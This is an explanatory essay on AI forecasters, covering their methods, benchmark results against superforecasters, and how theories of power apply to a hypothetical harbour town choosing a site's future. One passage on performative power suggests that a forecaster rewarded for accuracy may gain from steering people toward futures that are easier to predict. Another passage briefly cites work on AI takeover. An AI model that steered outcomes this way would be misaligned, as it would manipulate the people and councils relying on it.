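# Agenda control, non-decisions and the power of trusted AI forecasters

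## AI forecasters, the trust placed in them, and the three faces of power

An AI forecaster is a system, usually a language model with research tools, that estimates the probability of future events. A user asks a question, such as whether a government will fall before the summer, and minutes later receives a percentage and the reasoning behind it. During 2026 the best of these systems came to roughly match the best human forecasters on questions that are resolved within months, and they cost far less to consult. Traders, companies and the British government have used them.

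Forecasts help people choose between futures. They may also affect which futures people regard as open to choice, since a town has little reason to debate something that a reliable source gives a 2% chance, and its residents have little reason to hope for it. This possibility connects forecasting with an older argument in political science. Since the early 1960s, theorists of power have argued that people hold power by controlling what gets discussed and influencing what others want, as well as by winning open decisions, which is only the most visible way. They were writing about officials, business leaders and local elites. Little work has applied the theory to AI forecasters, so the connection is largely inferred by combining research on power with separate research on forecasters.

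### From question to probability

For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (subordinate runs of the model, each researching part of the question) and opened 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, with a written explanation and 212 cited sources, for $8. It explained that a halving would require vaccines or sprays that work against more than 200 viruses, regulatory approval in time, and a public willing to take precautions against a mild illness, and that each of these was unlikely. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5–10%.

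Most of the leading systems reach such a figure by similar steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes Cassi AI's system, which first breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. For a question about whether a new port will open by 2035, the sub-questions might be how often such projects finish on time, who is paying, and whether the project has its permits. The system then retrieves recent material and discards anything outdated or irrelevant. Several language models make forecasts from what remains, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

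The forecasting step can be simple. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests between people and bots, has published the prompt it gives its own simple bots. It contains the question, the exact criteria for settling it, a summary of the news and the date. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. To combine several forecasts on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the median, or middle value. Forecasts of 4%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 30% give 8%, so the unusually high forecast does not pull the result up.

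Many developers add a last correction, and understanding it requires two standard measures of a forecaster's quality. *Calibration* means that events the forecaster gives a probability of, say, 30% happen 30% of the time. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

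Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster informative. Suppose that ten towns each plan a port and three of the ports open. Forecaster A gave every port a 30% chance, and is therefore perfectly calibrated. A's penalty is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 for each port that opened and 0.3² = 0.09 for each that did not, so A's average penalty is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Forecaster B gave 80% to the three ports that opened and 10% to the other seven, for an average penalty of (3 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.019. B's calibration is slightly off because B was too cautious in both directions, but unlike A, B distinguished the ports that would open from those that would not. Answering 50% every time would give an average penalty of 0.25, barely worse than A's.

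The correction, called Platt scaling, uses a system's past record. If events it put at 80% have happened 90% of the time, the developer fits a curve that raises its future forecasts of 80%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, found that this improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, a small but statistically solid gain. It also found that the choice of underlying model mattered more than anything built around it, and that good tooling helped about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

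### Level with the best humans, on short questions

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) begins with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about fundamentals, and wondered what their expertise amounted to. Forecasting tournaments later identified a small group of people with unusually good records, the superforecasters, who are the usual yardstick for AI. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days.

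Claims that AI had reached that standard began before 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, reported results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. But the comparison used questions whose answers were already known, and a system with web search may find an article written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats such backtests with suspicion for this reason, although it rates this one the most careful of its kind.

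ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, avoids the problem by using only questions about events that have not happened yet. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute reported that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first AI to do so. The institute added that it had to extrapolate from 2024 human figures, and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

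Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* stressed the first two points. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is serious. AI systems keep improving, but the benchmark compares them with a single human exercise from July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and trials have shown that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. ForecastBench shows participants the market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

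In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested the suspicion that forecasters copy market prices, using 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index from 0 to 100, on which an uninformed guess scores 50 (Epoch AI). In August 2026 a forecaster who repeated the price would have scored about 70.9 on market questions, against 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. The copying charge therefore leaves the comparison between the two more or less intact, but it makes their shared achievement smaller, because both improve only modestly on a price that anyone can look up.

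The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline. No result from it appears to have come out by early December.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, the forecasting site's seasonal tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, laertes, told the Hindustan Times that it had taken him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. The London company Mantic came second. According to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), Mantic had given the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election about a 40% chance when the consensus was near 30%. Anyone can enter the cup, so its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. Luck also plays a large part in a contest of this size, and in the spring humans took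 the top two places.

FutureEval provides a stricter comparison. In this benchmark, bots answer the same live questions as ten professional forecasters recruited by Metaculus. In the spring round, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots so that they could not copy them. When Metaculus (2026) launched the benchmark under that name in February, it projected that AI would overtake the professionals by the middle of 2027. In the latest round, which Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the two sides were almost exactly level. The scores below are those of a team of the best bots against the team of professionals, in points per question, where zero means equal performance.

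| Round | Bot team's score | Clear win for the humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer round, down from nine in the spring. The two rounds of 2026 no longer support Good Judgment's statement in July that the professionals had led every contest by a large margin. The best reading of these rounds and ForecastBench is that AI and professional forecasters are roughly equal on questions that resolve within a few months.

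### Users, trust and publicity

Price explains much of the interest in AI forecasters. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, the Hindustan Times reports, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Institutions used to reserve such forecasts for a handful of very important questions. Now a reader can order one about a charity in the morning's news, as Alexander did. Metaculus has its own tool, Autocast, and in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes asking it about a war between the United States and China.

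Financial firms have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts. Mantic's co-founder, Toby Shevlane, told the news agency AFP that customers already use its forecasts to make trading decisions (The Straits Times, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). Mantic also gives a large American company likely scenarios for how its industry will be regulated, and it has worked for the British government. An investor in Mantic told CNA that some firms and government agencies have built its AI into their own work, though Mantic would not name its customers. The newest systems can also write their own questions.

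None of this shows that the users trust what they buy. In the sense that matters for power, trusting a forecaster means acting on its forecasts without checking the reasons for each one. This definition concerns what people do rather than how they feel about AI, so an official who dislikes AI but copies its figure into the budget still trusts it. Such trust can be reasonable. The answer about colds took five minutes to produce, and reading its 212 sources would take days. Anyone who checked every forecast that thoroughly would lose most of the time the system saves, so it is more sensible to check the system's track record.

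AI forecasters' track record covers a narrower range than the questions people ask. The Metaculus Cup has a horizon of four months, while many institutions need to look years ahead. Skill also carries over unevenly from one subject to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, notes that the best human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating progress in AI. In the summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI went on to solve one. One such miss proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

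How far people will trust AI forecasters is uncertain. Alexander thinks they have some advantages over human experts. An "11% chance" sounds natural from a computer but falsely precise from a pundit, and a branded product can build a reputation in a way that a panel of little-known specialists cannot. These are guesses, and his own behaviour is evidence against them. He asked two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement has put a great deal of money and effort into. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at, and remained hopeful. A sceptic could call that motivated reasoning, and Alexander half admits it, but given the gaps in the record he may have been right.

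It also matters who knows about a forecast. A *public forecast* is one known to people whose behaviour affects the outcome; otherwise the forecast is private. A hedge fund that buys a forecast of next month's rainfall has a private one, since nothing the fund does will change the weather. An election forecast in a newspaper is public, because voters and donors read it. A forecast can be public without being published. If only the members of a central bank's rate-setting committee see a forecast of their own next decision, it is public because they will make that decision. A private forecast can also leak through what its owner does with it. When a fund trades on its forecast of a company's collapse, it moves the share price, and lenders who watch the price may draw their own conclusions. This last step is an inference, but a small one, since many of the first customers are traders.

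### Three faces of power and a harbour town

Robert Dahl, who studied American city politics around 1960, identified power with prevailing over others in an open decision, which scholars now call the first face of power. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that power has a second face, control over which issues and options come up for decision. In 1974 Steven Lukes added a third, shaping what people believe and want so that no conflict arises.

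In a hypothetical harbour town, the steelworks is closing, and the town must choose whether to replace it with a container port, a university campus or housing. The site is the only large one on the waterfront. The council consults a trusted AI forecaster. It has used the same system for several years to predict tax receipts and building costs, the predictions have generally been accurate, and nobody at the town hall reads the reasons behind them any more.

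For each of the three options, the council asks how likely the site is to provide at least 1,000 jobs within ten years if the town chooses that option. The forecaster gives 60% for the port, 25% for the campus and 10% for housing. Ten years is far longer than any contest that AI forecasters have won. They also did markedly worse on questions of the form "what will happen if we do this?" when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The system's good record on tax receipts and building costs is weak evidence of how well it handles such long periods or questions of this form.

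The council publishes the three figures. Shipping companies, the university's governors, the banks that would lend the money, and school-leavers wondering whether to stay all read them. Some of the steelworkers would rather keep a smaller works open under new owners, but that option is not on the council's list, so nobody has asked the forecaster about it and there is no figure for it.

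## What power is, and whether an AI forecaster can have it

Suppose the harbour town's council chooses the port, but would have chosen the campus without the 60% forecast. The forecast has then changed the town's future. Whether the forecaster has power over the town is a separate question, because theorists disagree about what power is, and some think only people and organisations can have it.

### Power, causation and luck

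Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) gives the usual starting definition, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B "to do something that B would not otherwise do". A man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all comply, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes them turn off a road they would have followed does have power over them.

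Dahl also proposed measuring the amount of A's power over B as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does not. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor leaves the chance at 1%, so M is zero. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98. A full description would also include the base of the power (the resource behind it, here the right to fail students), the means (the threat) and the scope (holiday reading).

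If the council had a 50% chance of choosing the port before it saw the forecast and an 80% chance afterwards, M is 0.3. The calculation is the same if A is a computer. Dahl limited power to relations among people, but only to keep the subject manageable, and he granted that people commonly speak of things having power too.

This measure counts too many things as power, however. A thermometer outside the town hall may raise the chance that a councillor puts on a coat from 20% to 90%, which gives an M of 0.7, yet few people would say it has power over the council. Somebody who could set the display at will would have power over what councillors wear, but a working thermometer can only show the temperature. So power seems to require a choice between acts with different effects. Dahl does not use the thermometer example, and he deliberately avoided the question of how power relates to causation,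 but the requirement fits later theorists' description of power as an ability. Lukes defends that view in *Nobody to shoot?*, a dialogue with the political theorist Clarissa Hayward. Building on the philosopher Peter Morriss, who treats power as a capacity to bring about effects, Lukes holds that agents can have power they never exercise. For example, a newspaper owner who could sack the editor has some power over the front page even without contacting the editor.

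Dahl used "influence" as a synonym for power, but it is a better word for the effect itself, whether or not anyone could have chosen a different effect, so the thermometer has influence. Authority is a standing that other people recognise. A harbour master can order a ship to wait because the law gives harbour masters that right, and people believe an engineer's warning about a bridge because of what engineers know. The council has the harbour master's kind of authority, and a trusted forecaster has at most the engineer's kind.

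Luck is easier to mistake for power. In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry distinguished them using a subtraction much like Dahl's. He defined people's success as their chance of getting the outcome they want, and their luck as their chance of getting it if they do nothing. Success minus luck is the difference their actions make. If the council has an 80% chance of choosing the port whether or not a shipping company lobbies for it, the company is merely lucky. If lobbying raises the chance from 50% to 80%, the company has added 30 percentage points. Keith Dowding later wrote of the "systematic luck" of groups whose place in society regularly brings them what they want without effort. Forecasts could plausibly extend such luck. If ports have usually found lenders, a forecaster that learns from the past will rate the next port highly, and the shipping companies will benefit without having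 done anything.

### Power without intention

Many definitions of power require more than an effect. *Studying Power* (Who Rules America) quotes Max Weber's definition, which sociologists often prefer, of power as people's chance of realising their own will even when others resist. Bertrand Russell defined power in 1938 as the production of intended effects, and the sociologist Dennis Wrong later required that the powerful both intend and foresee the effects. By such definitions, an AI forecaster has power only if it wants something from the people it affects. Developers generally train and select forecasters for accuracy, which does not obviously give a forecaster a stake in whether the town gets a port.

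Requiring intention excludes too many familiar cases, though. Lukes's example in the dialogue with Hayward is bad housing in older American cities. A landlord who turns away black tenants intends the result. City officials who never think about the housing shortage don't intend it, but Lukes counts them as powerful too, because they could have relieved the shortage and failed to. Dahl's M does not depend on intention either. If a son always goes swimming when his father asks him to mow the lawn, Dahl would say that the father has a "negative power" over him.

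Power seems to require that its holder could have foreseen roughly what an act would do, but the better view is that the holder need not have intended it. Hayward similarly reads Lukes as saying that the powerful are those who can affect others predictably and significantly. For example, someone who pulls levers blindfolded changes a great deal but does not control the results, because they cannot foresee them.

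### Can a machine be powerful?

Lukes gives a reason for counting the careless officials, which is that people hold one another responsible for consequences that nobody intended. Part of the point of locating power, he argues, is to fix responsibility. This leads to an argument that no machine can hold power:

1. Power belongs only to agents whom others can hold responsible for what they do or fail to do.
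2. An AI forecaster is not such an agent.
3. So an AI forecaster cannot hold power, however much its forecasts change.

Lukes nearly states this whole argument himself in his 2025 preface to *Power: A Radical View*, published by Circus Bazaar. He declines to predict how AI will affect power, except to note that it empowers people with the expertise to use it over those without. But he maintains that people attribute social and political power to individual or collective agents, and not to "machines or algorithms". For the second premise he relies on an argument by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans that large AI models are a cultural and social technology, comparable to print, libraries or markets. On their account, such models reorganise what humans have already produced. They have no conception of truth, do not revise their picture of the world in light of new evidence,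 and develop no goals. Lukes adds that they cannot stand back and distinguish what is moral from what is merely customary.

Some of this is a poor description of the AI agents of 2026. A forecaster that plans its own research and discards stale material is revising its estimates in light of evidence. It also chooses means to an end, which is agency in a thin sense, and some philosophers think thin agency is enough for holding power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats AI systems as possible holders of power. He considers the objection that nothing can pursue goals unless it cares about them, and replies that a system might pursue goals in the relevant sense without caring. He is discussing a future seizure of power, which he takes seriously but does not predict, so his argument establishes little about a system that answers questions for a council. Bahrami (2025) takes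 the middle position that AI is not an agent but has an "agential quality", which comes partly from how people use it and partly from the relative autonomy of its algorithms.

None of this refutes the second premise, which concerns responsibility. If the port fails, the town cannot get an apology or damages from the forecaster. The developer can retrain the forecaster, but that doesn't hold it to account, just as repairing a bridge doesn't hold the bridge to account.

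The first premise is easier to doubt. Morriss listed three uses for the concept of power, and assigning blame is only one of them. People also need to know who or what can bring about the results they care about, and to judge how free a society leaves its members from the power of others. Barry's example of the first need is the CIA, which has to know whom to bribe. Similarly, a shipping company that wants the port has a practical reason to find out that the council follows the forecaster, whether or not anyone could blame the forecaster. Some rulers, too, have had power when nobody could fairly hold them responsible. A six-year-old king whose seal turns a document into law has power of some kind, though his regent usually has more. Lukes requires an agent for all three uses, but for two of them it is enough that the agent could make a difference.

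The argument therefore gives a good reason to blame people and organisations for a forecaster's effects, but it does not show that a machine could never hold power in the other two senses.

### The people behind the forecaster

A simpler reply is that somebody else holds the power. In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index of who has power over whom in the world of AI. They deliberately assign power to groups such as technology companies, governments, universities and the public, not to algorithms. In Dahl's vocabulary, which they build on, data, computing power and capable models are bases of power, and a base is inert until somebody uses it.

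A forecaster fits this description well. The council can use it as a base when it asks for figures that support a plan, and the developer can use it when it alters the model. But the reply holds only if someone is in a position to choose the effect, and sometimes no one is. The developer may never have heard of the town, and the council did not choose the 60%. Each bank decides on its own loan after reading the figure, and no bank can tell what all the others will do. If the campus loses its lenders this way, many people will have contributed to a result that none of them controlled.

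Lukes would call such an outcome structural and would not use the word "power" for it. Hayward objects in her half of the dialogue that the constraints housing markets put on the poor are social in origin and very often open to change, so theorists who care about freedom should criticise them even when no identifiable person could have prevented them. In *On power and responsibility*, Hayward (2006) proposes asking whether the people affected can help to reshape the arrangement, a test that does not require finding a culprit. Lukes and Hayward agree that people can share political responsibility for putting right an outcome that many contributed to and no one is to blame for.

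Michel Foucault went further. In Bahrami's summary, he held that power is omnipresent because it comes from everywhere, and that the distinct role of a ruling class matters less. In 1992 the political theorist Peter Digeser called this a "fourth face" of power, in which power produces the people it acts on, including their identities and their ideas of what is normal. A Foucauldian would be less interested in who influenced the council than in how the town's school-leavers came to see the 25% forecast as part of who they are.

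The structural accounts describe the banks better than Lukes does, but they make it hard to distinguish the forecaster's part from that of the planning laws or the price of steel, since all of these constrain the town. *Re-structuring Power* (Bates, 2010) concludes that neither Lukes nor Hayward fully explains how power can lie in agents and structures at once. One can at least ask how much would change if a forecaster made different forecasts.

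### Measuring the power of a predictor

Computer scientists have a definition built for that purpose. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted to measure how far a firm can change a population by changing its algorithm. They define performative power as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where the sum runs over every u in U. The symbols mean the following:

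- U is the population, u is one member of it, and |U| is the number of members.
- F is the set of actions open to the firm, and f is one of them, such as putting a different predictive model into service.
- z(u) is what the investigator records about person u as things stand.
- z_f(u) is what the investigator would have recorded if the firm had taken action f.
- dist is a chosen measure of the distance between the two.
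- E is the expected value, which averages over chance.
- sup, the supremum, is in simple cases the largest value that any action in F can produce.

Suppose 1,000 school-leavers in the harbour town are each recorded as 1 if they stay and 0 if they leave. The developer's system gives the port 60%, and two other versions the developer could release would give 40% and 20%. If the 40% forecast would change the decisions of 50 school-leavers and the 20% forecast would change those of 150, the average changes per person are 0.05 and 0.15, and P is the larger, 0.15.

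The definition is designed to settle several of the earlier disputes. It does not require intention, since an investigator can calculate P without knowing what the firm wants or whether the firm gets it. It covers unused power, because it measures the most the firm could do. It assigns the power to the firm that runs the algorithm, much as Kim and colleagues do. It is also close to Dahl's measure, because for one person and one yes-or-no response, P is at least as large as the change in probability that any action in F would bring about.

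But P measures the ability to change what people do, which is less than the ability to get a particular result. If 75 of the 150 would now leave and the other 75 would now stay, P is still 0.15, although the number who stay has not changed. P also depends on what the investigator includes in F. If F contains every figure that the developer could publish, including false ones, a trusted forecaster's P will be high. If F contains only the forecaster's honest best estimate, there is only one option and P is zero, as with the thermometer. The exception is when several different forecasts would each prove correct once people had reacted to them.

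A firm with performative power can make its predictions more accurate in two ways. It can learn, by fitting its model better to how people already behave, or steer, by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the extra accuracy from steering is at most a fixed multiple of P, so a firm without performative power can only learn. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may therefore have a stake in the town's future after all, if some futures are easier to predict than others.

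### Monopoly and competition

The economist Oskar Morgenstern noted in 1928 that a forecast by a monopolist affects events differently from one among several competing forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates this with traffic. A navigation service used by millions of drivers can fill or empty a road by predicting how busy it will be. If a rival takes half the drivers, each service moves less traffic.

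Hardt and colleagues derived the same pattern from a simple model. In it, people adapt to a firm's algorithm to get a favourable decision, as video makers do to climb a ranking. The most effort they will spend is the difference between the value of the service to them and the value of their next-best option. If the service is worth 10 and the alternative 7, the firm can extract at most 3 in effort. Even a monopolist has no power when the alternative is equally good. A firm has the most power when it is a monopolist and can tailor its decisions to each person. When two firms offer perfect substitutes and people always choose the better deal, each firm's performative power falls to zero, just as two sellers of identical goods can compete away all their profit.

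AI forecasters may have power even though they compete and a council can buy a second opinion for a few dollars. The result that competition removes power assumes that people compare services and switch, but a town hall that has used one system for years may do neither. The theory also allows for collusion, in which case the firms together have the power of a monopoly. Something similar could happen without collusion if the companies' products all run on the same few language models, because one change to a model could move all their forecasts together. The model's developer could then have a lot of power, while each forecasting company would have little. This is an inference from the theory, and no study appears to have tested it.

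### An experiment with search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power for online search. The background was a European antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in its search results. The size of the effect on web traffic was in dispute.

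The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that imitated changes to it. For each search, the extension randomly kept Google's order, swapped two of the top three results, or hid adverts and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension collected 45,625 usable clicks from 85 people, nearly all of them on Google.

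Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when moved down one place, a loss of about 44%. It lost more than half its clicks when moved down two places. On the few searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when a one-place demotion was combined with adverts and boxes. The result shown first received the most clicks on average in every arrangement. Relevance still mattered, because Google's first choice did better at the top than the results that replaced it.

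These figures give a lower bound, since Google could do more than move a link by one place. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use them to make a rough estimate for a rival shopping site. They suppose that 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the site ranks first or second, and that the average effect is a fifth smaller than 66%. Google could then influence about 30% of that traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). All the inputs except the effect on clicks are assumptions. That effect comes from a randomised experiment and is fairly solid, although the researchers recruited the participants through personal contacts.

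Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on an AI forecaster, and it would be harder than the search study, which could assume that one person's clicks do not affect another's. That assumption fails in the harbour town because the banks watch what the shipping companies do, and the school-leavers watch what everyone else does. Researchers would have to randomise forecasts across whole towns, so some towns would plan their futures using figures that the researchers had altered.

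### Acting before anyone decides

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, accept the three faces of power but argue that AI calls for a fourth, "pre-emptive power", which works by anticipating what is likely to happen and shaping it in advance. Their examples include hospital teams that use predictive models to decide which patients to treat first and trading algorithms that reposition a portfolio within milliseconds. By the time anyone makes a visible decision, they write, such systems have already filtered out many possible futures. They locate this power in whole systems of data, models, routines and people.

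The proposal comes in a short discussion paper that offers concepts but no new evidence, and its claim to identify a new face of power is weak. Bachrach and Baratz's second face already covers power that removes options before a decision. A hospital model that moves a patient down the queue does this faster and more often than a committee could, but that is a difference of degree. Digeser had also already used the term "fourth face" for something else.

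Tumin and Edelmann argue that forecasts have limited power when they merely appear in a report, and more when an organisation connects them to thresholds, alerts and automatic responses. Suppose the town hall adopted a rule that no project with less than a 30% chance of meeting its target goes to public consultation. The campus, at 25%, and housing, at 10%, would be dropped without a vote. The forecaster would be no more capable than before, but a low forecast would now be enough to exclude a project, because whoever wrote the rule gave it that effect.

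### Who holds the power in the harbour town

Together, these pieces give a workable rule, though no single source states it. People or organisations hold power over an outcome through the forecaster if they could have changed that outcome by changing the forecast, the question or the use made of the answer, and could have roughly foreseen the effect. They hold this power even if they never use it and intend nothing by it. The forecaster itself holds power only to the extent that it makes such choices and nobody else controls or checks them. In either case, responsibility stays with people and organisations.

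By this rule, the council holds most of the power. It chose the options and the jobs target, could have guessed that such a target would favour a port over housing, and decided to stop reading the reasons. The developer has great influence over many towns, but it has little power over this one if it can't tell how changing its model would affect the site. If a shipping company paid the developer to make ports look better, both would have power. Without such a deal or any lobbying, shipping companies that benefit from the choice of a port are lucky rather than powerful.

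The forecaster, as the council now uses it, has a great deal of influence but hardly any power, because it only returns its best estimate in answer to a fixed question about fixed options. It would gain power if the council also let it write the questions, as the newest systems can, and adopted its list of options without reading it. The steelworkers who want to keep a smaller works open can change neither the list nor the question, so they have no power through the forecaster.

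## The first face: forecasts that settle decisions

The first face of power is the easiest to study because people disagree openly, one side prevails, and a researcher can try to find out who was responsible. The classic attempt is Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. Its method shows what an AI forecaster would have to do to count as powerful in this sense, and why a researcher could easily overlook one.

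### Counting successes in New Haven

Dahl wanted to know who really governed a city where nearly every adult could vote but wealth, social standing and access to officials were very unequal. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners held almost a third of the city's property by assessed value. He studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations for public office. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review from the period, describes how he used interviews and public records to identify everyone involved in these decisions from 1955 to 1959.

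For each decision, Dahl noted who had proposed the option that won, who had vetoed someone else's proposal and who had made a proposal that failed. He counted the first two as successes and the third as a defeat. In a passage that Lukes quotes, Dahl ranked the people with the largest share of all the successes as the most influential. If the participants had 40 successes between them and the mayor had 10, the mayor's share was 25%. This measure favors people who take part in many disputes, since a banker who entered only one and won it would have a share of just 2.5%.

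Dahl found that only a few people had much direct influence, and they were mostly different people in each area. He rejected the theory that a secret group of rich businessmen ran New Haven, partly because none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed hinted at one. Ordinary voters had indirect influence, because elected leaders kept voters' likely reactions in mind.

Bachrach and Baratz objected that the method misses proposals that nobody gets to make, which is the second face of power. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, replies that they attacked only one of the book's six measures of influence. Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, objects that Dahl misjudged even the open decisions. He uses archives and Dahl's own interview transcripts to argue that business leaders and Yale University were behind the redevelopment. A Yale trustee had lobbied the federal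 government for the money, and a redevelopment official had told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing happened in the city without the support of the First New Haven National Bank. One official's remark is weak evidence, but it points to a real gap in the method. If politicians check with a bank before they propose anything, the bank never needs to use a veto, so it has no successes to count.

A forecaster would be just as hard to detect. Suppose the harbour town's council votes for the port over the campus. Dahl's table would record a success for the councillor who proposed the port and a defeat for the one who proposed the campus. The forecaster proposed and vetoed nothing, so it would score zero even if its 60% forecast had decided the vote. To see its effect, a researcher would have to compare the vote with how the council would have voted without the forecast, which is the kind of comparison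 Dahl's earlier measure, M, uses.

A forecast might settle such a vote in three ways. A rule agreed beforehand can tie an action to the forecast, the forecast can sway people who are free to ignore it, or it can serve as cover for a choice they have already made.

### Money released by a threshold

Humanitarian agencies use forecasts to trigger aid before a disaster, a practice they call anticipatory action. In 2025 they activated these schemes 146 times in 54 countries and released almost $120 million, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). One of the main funders, the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF, 2025), explains that each scheme has a forecast-based trigger, agreed activities, money set aside in advance, and a plan for learning from the results.

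The scheme for storms in the Philippines has a readiness trigger, which is the signal for agencies to prepare, and an action trigger, which starts the aid. Such triggers use data from national forecasting centres, such as wind speeds, rainfall and storm category, and CERF guarantees to release the money as soon as the indicators reach the agreed levels. On 13 November 2024, as Typhoon Man-yi approached, the readiness trigger was met. But the agencies needed 72 hours before landfall to carry out their plans, and the action trigger was not met in time. CERF, the UN's Resident Coordinator (its senior official in the country) and the agencies then redirected $7 million of the planned projects to a rapid response, as the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA's anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response* describes.

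Officials still found a way to spend the money when the rule produced an unwelcome result. In Mauritania, the government formally adopted a similar plan for drought in 2025. The following year, forecasts from the national weather service passed the agreed thresholds, which released funds to help 120,000 people (Middle East Online's *Mauritania bets on early intervention to shield 120,000 people from drought*). The people who had set the thresholds and the budget a year earlier prevailed, while the forecasters did their usual work.

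However, a threshold makes small differences between forecasts very important. Suppose the national government promises to pay for half of the harbour town's port if the AI forecaster gives the port at least a 50% chance of meeting its jobs target. The town would get the money with a forecast of 51% but not 49%, although nobody could tell from the port's later results which forecast was better. Technical choices can then decide whether the town gets the grant. If the system runs five models and they give 41%, 47%, 49%, 55% and 68%, the median is 49% and the mean is 52%. A developer who chose the median years ago, for good statistical reasons, would have lost the town its grant without knowing it, while one who knew about the grant and could switch to the mean would have power over the town.

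### How far people move

Most users of forecasts have no such rule and can ignore the number. Researchers measure how much people follow a forecast by asking for their estimate, showing them the forecast and asking again. If someone moves from 40% to 50% after seeing a forecast of 60%, they have moved half the distance to the forecast, so the weight on the advice is 0.5.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured how far 69 people playing a city manager moved their forecasts towards advice. In each round, the players forecast a municipal figure, such as the number of applications for a grant, saw a recommendation and forecast again. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance and only labelled them as coming from the city's AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The best-fitting weights on the advice were 0.65 for the city's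 AI and 0.55 for each of the other two. When the researchers instead averaged each person's movement, the weights were 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. The rankings differ mainly because the first method gives more importance to rounds in which the advice was far from the player's own estimate. The study shows that people usually move about four to six tenths of the way towards the advice, but it cannot show that they prefer an AI to a human, because the ranking depends on the method and the sources appeared with different tasks.

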